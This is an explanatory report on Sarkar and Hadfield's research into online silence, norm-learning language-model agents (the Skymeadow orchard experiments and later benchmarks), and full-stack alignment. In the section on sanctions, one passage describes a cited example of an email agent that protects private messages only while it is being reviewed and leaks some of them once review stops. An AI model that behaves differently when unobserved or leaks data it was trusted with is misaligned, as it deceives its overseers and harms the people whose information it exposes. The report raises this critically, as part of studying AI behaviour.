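All these results come from simulations and haven't been tested against real posts or surveys. Sarkar and Hadfield mention research that found more conflict-driven content on Gab, which attracted users who objected to Twitter's moderation, and low polarization on Bluesky for most topics. Both findings fit the model, but people chose those platforms for many reasons. Sarkar and Hadfield also acknowledge that their model covers only one platform, so it can't formally account for users moving between platforms.

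### Proposed remedies

The researchers suggest two changes platforms could make, though they didn't simulate either. Platforms could be more lenient toward harsh language from people with moderate opinions. They could also show people with extreme opinions more content from participatory organizations, since these people would speak anyway and might form more accurate beliefs about the other side.

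Both would require a platform to treat people differently because of their opinions. In the paper's example, someone who opposes all animal testing would face tighter limits than someone who accepts it for some purposes. Sarkar and Hadfield acknowledge that this may be unacceptable. The only alternative they see is strong rules of civility for everyone, like those in legislatures, but such rules are hard to reconcile with their finding that penalizing everyone's rhetoric equally silences moderates first. They consider the problem worth solving partly because legislators use social media to gauge public opinion and developers train AI models on what people post there.

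### The spiral of silence

In *The Spiral of Silence*, Noelle-Neumann (1974) proposed that people watch their social environment and fear isolation more than being wrong. Those who think they are in the minority go quiet, which makes their side look even smaller and silences more of them. Her theory separates the majority from the minority, while Sarkar and Hadfield's published model separates moderates from people with strong opinions. In their model, moderates on both sides can fall silent even when the sides are equal in size.

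Gaisbauer, Olbrich and Banisch, in *The dynamics of opinion expression* (2019), had already modeled the spiral of silence as a game in which people either speak or stay silent, and their perception of opinion depends on their network. *How social feedback processing in the brain shapes collective opinion processes* (2020) describes how a close-knit minority can silence a majority in such a model, because members of the majority who speak rarely get support and are often challenged. In a later study of this kind of game, *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a group that is always outnumbered locally can still speak as long as the other side is silent. Sarkar and Hadfield replaced the network with viewpoint organizations, which let them ask what a media outlet would gain by distorting beliefs.

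As evidence for the spiral of silence, Sarkar and Hadfield cite *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018), a meta-analysis of 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. The correlation between people's perception of the opinion climate and their willingness to speak was 0.10, which accounts for about 1 percent of the variation, and it was no weaker online than offline. Sarkar and Hadfield called the online effect "strong" in 2023, which is hard to justify with a correlation that small. In the 2026 paper they say only that researchers can establish it empirically. The largest effect, 0.34, was for conversations with family, friends or neighbours about issues that touched people directly, whereas the model is about strangers. The studies also measured whether people felt that others agreed with them, rather than whether they expected harsh language.

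### Conviction and mistaken beliefs

Some people speak out no matter what they think their audience believes. McGraw Hill's *Spiral of Silence Theory* quotes the objection that feeling outnumbered would not make either side of the abortion debate give up. Noelle-Neumann's theory allows for this with a "hard core" who stick to their opinion even when outnumbered. In Sarkar and Hadfield's model, such people have opinions near 0 or 1 and get a high payoff from speaking. In the 2023 paper, Sarkar and Hadfield suggest that the opinion value could stand for conviction, assertiveness or loudness.

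But a person can hold a moderate opinion with strong conviction, such as that animal testing is wrong except for life-saving drugs. The model gives this person little reason to speak. Sarkar and Hadfield justify this by arguing that a person who agrees with every part of a proposal gets more out of supporting it than one with reservations. That is an assumption, and if passionate moderates are common, fewer moderates will fall silent than the model predicts. The assumption also limits how well the model explains hostility. In the model, rhetoric rises with opinion strength, which doesn't account for a person with mild views who despises the other side.

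People who misjudge their audience are less of a problem, since silence in the model is rational given what a person believes, even if the belief is wrong. Their errors come from misleading signals and from treating the people who post as representative. A more careful reader would allow for those who stay silent, but as Sarkar and Hadfield point out, people stay out of a discussion for many reasons, so it is hard to tell from silence what they think. The researchers don't assume a built-in bias such as the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's opinion. Under the paper's payoff rule, that bias would usually encourage people to speak.

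## Agents that learn a group's norms, and work at Western, 2024–2026

Groups enforce most of their norms without police. A driver who refuses to let others merge gets honked at, and a worker who takes credit for other people's ideas stops getting help. These responses are sanctions, penalties that members of a group impose on someone who breaks a norm. Sanctioning usually has a downside for the punisher too, if only an awkward moment, and one person's disapproval is easy to ignore. Sarkar's work on norms builds on a 2012 theory by Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast about how ordinary people come to punish the same things.

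In the theory, a group needs a classification institution, such as a chief or a court, that declares which actions are acceptable and which are punishable. Everyone must know the classification and know that the others know it. Members also need a reason to help punish violations. If both conditions hold, even selfish people will mostly comply, because they can expect many others to punish them if they don't.

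The classification can be informal. For example, any local driver could state the rule about merging, even though nobody announces it. A formal institution becomes useful when circumstances or members change, because it can settle a new case for everyone at once. Why people punish strangers is still an open question. They may have an innate taste for it, or they may fear sanctions for failing to do so.

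A group's norms, institutions and sanctions make up its normative infrastructure. In July 2023, Sarkar gave an invited talk in London to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI. She presented normative systems as a research agenda. Her first paper on the subject followed ten months later.

### Adding a game about punishment

In *Normative Modules* (2024), Sarkar, Blair and colleagues applied the theory to generative agents, software that uses a large language model to interpret its surroundings and choose actions. They wanted an agent that could join an established group and work out whose rules the group follows. This is part of normative competence, the ability to recognize a group's norms and institutions, comply with them and help enforce them.

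Their analysis starts from a cooperation dilemma, in which some plan gives the group the highest total payoff, but a player can do better by departing from it while everyone else sticks to it. In an invented example, four farmers agree to grow apples, and each earns 10. If one grows bananas instead, that farmer earns 12 and the other three earn 8 each, so the total falls from 40 to 36.

The researchers then add a sanction game, in which each player decides which actions to treat as offences and can penalise offenders. These penalties are subtracted from the payoffs in the original game. If each criticism lowers the offender's payoff by 1 and all three neighbours object, the banana grower ends up with 9 and would have done better growing apples. If only one neighbour objects, the banana grower gets 11 and still does better by cheating.

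When players meet repeatedly, the sanction game has infinitely many equilibria, including some in which they punish harmless behaviour. The farmers therefore need to coordinate on what to punish, which is another equilibrium selection problem.

Sarkar and colleagues propose that a classification institution solves this by creating a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, an outside signal guides each player's choice, and nobody gains by ignoring it as long as the others follow it. The standard example is a traffic light. If a light in the left-turn game gives each driver priority half the time, each driver averages 1.5, compared with 0.15 when both choose at random. Neither gains by ignoring the light, because running a red causes a crash and waiting at a green wastes the turn. A chief who announces "apples" coordinates the farmers' criticism in the same way.

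The mathematics contains two slips. In one, the researchers subtract a quantity v from each player's payoff as a cost, but their formula for the correlated equilibrium requires v to be higher for players who follow the institution. The text makes clear that they meant v to be lower for those players.

The second slip matters more. Under their Definition 2, read literally, a dilemma is resolved if sanctions deter just one profitable deviation. Suppose a farmer could also earn 15 by growing nothing and living off the neighbours' harvest. Three criticisms reduce that to 12, which is still more than 10, so freeloading is still profitable. The sanctions nevertheless meet the definition because they deter banana growing. The definition should require sanctions to deter every profitable deviation.

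### Working out which chieftain counts

The agent has to find the authoritative institution, the one the group actually follows when it acts and punishes. A title isn't enough to identify it, because a group may ignore its official chief.

The language model first proposes an action, such as picking bananas. The normative module then asks two questions about it:

- Will the community criticize this action?
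- Will the institution criticize it?

An institution whose judgments keep matching the community's is probably the authoritative one. The agent tracks these matches with the Weighted Majority Algorithm, a 1990s method for combining advice from sources of unknown reliability.

Suppose there are two chieftains, each with a starting weight of 1, and the agent halves a chieftain's weight after every wrong prediction of what the neighbours will criticize. If one chieftain is always right and the other is wrong three times, the second chieftain's weight falls to 1/8. The reliable chieftain then holds 1 out of a total of 9/8, or 8/9 of the weight, and the agent avoids whatever that chieftain would condemn. In principle, the agent could also follow a new announcement from the same chieftain without having to be criticized first.

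### The orchard experiments

To test the module, Sarkar and colleagues built a simulated farming community called Skymeadow, where agents can harvest apples, bananas, peaches, oranges or plums. At every time step, one or more chieftains announce which crop to pick. The neighbours follow hard-coded rules. The newcomer runs on GPT-4 and has instructions to "be a good citizen". The only sanction is verbal criticism.

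The researchers compared an agent with the module to a baseline agent without it. They ran each setting three times and measured what the newcomer harvested once its behaviour had settled, which took four to eight time steps.

In the first experiment, the only chieftain recommended apples, but the neighbours picked another fruit and criticized anyone who obeyed. With just one neighbour, the agent with the module still picked apples, and it did so more when there were more crops to choose from. That is an understandable mistake, since it had only one neighbour's behaviour to weigh against the chieftain's recommendation. With five neighbours, it almost entirely stopped picking apples. The baseline agent kept picking a high proportion of apples even when nobody else picked them.

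The second experiment had several chieftains, and the neighbours all followed the same one. The agent with the module obeyed that chieftain at least 90 percent of the time in every setting. The baseline agent often failed to settle on the right crop, especially when it had few neighbours.

The module helps an agent fit in, but these results don't show that the agent has learned which chieftain is in charge, because one that just copied its neighbours' crop would also have succeeded in both experiments. A better test would be to have the authoritative chieftain switch from apples to plums and see whether the newcomer switches before its neighbours do.

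The experiments also measured only harvesting, although normative competence includes helping to enforce norms. In a sample transcript, all four farmers shown pick bananas, and the newcomer then complains that many people are rushing to harvest apples, a criticism that gives nobody a reason to change.

Sarkar and colleagues claim that coordinated sanctions lead to higher average welfare, but they didn't measure this. They told the agents that the community does better with a single crop, without modelling any payoffs. They acknowledge that they didn't examine payoffs or the incentives to punish in depth.

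A more general objection is that an agent that follows norms to avoid sanctions may not follow them when nobody is watching. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) make this argument in *Norms at a Price* about AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. In their example, an email agent protects private messages while someone reviews its traffic, then leaks some of them to rescue a stalled negotiation once the review stops. They weren't writing about Normative Modules, whose agent learns about norms from its surroundings rather than from training. But that agent also chooses its actions by predicting criticism, and people can only criticize what they find out about.

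### Putting the rule on display

Sarkar was fourth of the seven authors on *Altared Environments*, a related paper presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues used 16 simple agents that learned by trial and reward, without a language model. The "altar" is a patch in the middle of the map that shows which colour of berry the group should plant.

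An agent gets 1 point for eating a berry, or 2 if the berry is its favourite colour. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Berries ripen faster when more of them are the same colour, so all the agents benefit from growing a single colour, but they disagree about which one. Planting earns nothing, so each agent would rather leave it to the others.

Agents can "zap" each other, which costs the target 10 points. Each agent is marked with the colour it last planted, and the mark may turn grey if it eats without planting again. The researchers compared three conditions:

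| Condition | Zapper's payoff for a red target | Zapper's payoff for any other target | Altar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | 0 | 0 | No |
| Hidden rule | −10 | +10 | No |
| Altar | −10 | +10 | Yes, showing red |

With free sanctioning, the agents never settled on a colour. In both other conditions, more than 95 percent of the berries ended up the same colour. *Altared Environments* reports that the altar group earned the most from berries, after subtracting the penalties for being zapped, and stayed ahead of the hidden-rule group throughout training. It also had fewer freeloaders. Agents in the altar group made more and more correct zaps as training went on, while those in the hidden-rule group largely stopped zapping. Enforcement is still useful after the field has turned red, because agents can stop planting and rely on others to do it.

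The experiment suggests that a visible rule makes enforcement easier to learn. It doesn't explain why anyone would enforce a rule without a reward, since the environment rewarded every correct zap. The altar always showed red, so an agent could have learned a fixed habit of zapping anyone who wasn't red. Trivedi and colleagues suggest changing the altar's message in future work, which would test whether agents use the message.

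### Later tests by Hadfield's group

Hadfield's group, now at Johns Hopkins University, published two harder tests in the autumn of 2026. Sarkar is not an author of either, but they help show how far the Skymeadow results might extend.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a newcomer discuss exam questions with two other agents. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, such as including a dagger symbol or writing "drendal" instead of "and". Newcomers with only a memory of past discussions largely failed to follow the rules. Adding a normative module helped, but the results depended heavily on its language model. Newcomers followed the rule about 69 percent of the time when the module used Gemma 4 31B and about 35 percent when it used GPT-5 Nano.

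The researchers then gave the other agents habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these along with the real rule, and the better they followed the rule, the more habits they copied. They kept copying even when it hurt their performance. When there was a 200-word limit and neighbours did things like opening with a sonnet, the Gemma modules' accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues describe their study as the first, to their knowledge, to evaluate normative competence in language models. They don't cite Normative Modules, which had tested a GPT-4 agent two years earlier. But their experiment can distinguish learning a norm from copying, which the orchard study could not.

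*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed an AI model as a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place with 50 possible hidden norms, such as which door to use or what shape a queue should take. After 200 steps of watching and taking part, the model had to complete a task without violating a norm. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 55.3 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 44 percent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7 percent, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm.

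The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from seeing others sanctioned, and almost nothing from watching others comply. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it had to keep its distance from members of another group. Other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this belief and went unpunished, but the model dropped it only after it was sanctioned itself. Human participants said they relied more on watching others. A new agent that has to break a rule to learn it would be a problem in a care home, one of the settings Li and colleagues have in mind.

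These scores are lower than the 90 percent in Skymeadow, but the tasks are very different. The orchard agent chose from at most five crops, chieftains named the options, and every neighbour picked the right one.

### The research programme at Western

Sarkar's profile at Western University describes three strands of research. The first is about AI systems that affect society as a whole, such as social media recommenders. Engineers can test whether a car brakes in time, but it is much harder to turn "don't increase polarization" into a testable requirement for a recommender. Sarkar wants to model such harms first, then use the models to design policy proposals. Her work on silence and false polarization is part of this strand.

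The second strand is about using language models as stand-ins for people in social and economic experiments. Researchers call such a simulated person *homo silicus*, a play on *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. Simulated subjects are cheap, and researchers can run the same experiment on them thousands of times. Sarkar notes that the rational-choice model has limitations too, and says she wants to study the "promises and pitfalls" of the new method.

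Normative Modules cites tests in which language models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma well but did worse at Battle of the Sexes. In that game, as in the left turn, the players prefer different equilibria. A simulation that uses language models might therefore predict failures of coordination that people would avoid. In the Skymeadow transcript, the newcomer also repeats almost the same complaint round after round, which few human farmers would do.

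The third strand, the safety of individuals who interact with AI, continues her doctoral work. Her cybersecurity project on semi-autonomous cars also fits here.

### Full-stack alignment

Sarkar was one of eight core contributors to *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a December 2025 position paper with 32 authors. It argues that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm people, because the operator may have the wrong goals. Full-stack alignment means aligning AI systems and the institutions around them, together, with what people value. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, but the platform measures daily active users and its investors look at quarterly revenue, so less of what the user wanted remains at each step. Since this is a joint paper, its arguments can't be attributed to Sarkar individually.

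Much of the paper is about how to represent values. Economists and AI developers often represent them as preferences, a ranking of outcomes inferred from people's choices. Edelman and colleagues object that a ranking treats all choices alike. Someone who puts work before family may be ambitious or under pressure, but the ranking is the same either way. It also leaves out people's reasons, such as valuing honesty because it makes trust possible. When two groups disagree about free speech, a ranking shows only that they want different things, which gives them no reasons to discuss.

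Economists have tried to fix this by excluding choices people make under conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide which conditions count, and can't use preferences to do it.

They also criticize plain text, such as a written list of principles for a chatbot. Suppose a student asks a chatbot that has been told to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. It could help the student pass by giving the answers, help them learn by refusing, or explain the concepts as a compromise. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which. Written principles can also include slogans like "Family Values", which may express a considered view or only loyalty to a political side. Edelman and colleagues support this criticism with examples, but they don't measure how often models that follow written principles go wrong, or whether their own approach would do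 better.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which set rules for what counts as a value without choosing anyone's values for them. In one existing method, interviewers ask people what they would pay attention to in a hard decision, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone who starts with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" may, on reflection, care about whether she can talk to a mentor she trusts. People with opposing views on abortion could agree on that. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent considered the process and its result fair. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

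The criticism of preferences is also relevant to Sarkar's earlier work, since her models of drivers and online speakers use utility functions. But predicting whether a driver will turn is a more modest aim than deciding what is good for the driver. She and Czarnecki had also already warned that fitted utilities don't reveal motives.

Edelman and colleagues' section on normatively competent agents comes closest to Sarkar's work in Toronto. They worry that AI agents working as drivers, remote workers or moderators could weaken norms the agents don't recognize. One example is a moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur, because it applies a rule without understanding the rule's purpose. The Skymeadow agent would have the same problem, since it learns whom to obey but not what a rule is for.

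The section suggests two remedies. An agent could imagine what rules the people affected would agree to, and ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way. It could also look for shared behaviour that individual desires don't explain. If everyone walks around a lawn even though cutting across would be quicker, there is probably a norm against walking on the grass. To infer this, an agent must distinguish a norm from a habit, which the newcomers in Wynn and colleagues' experiments couldn't reliably do.
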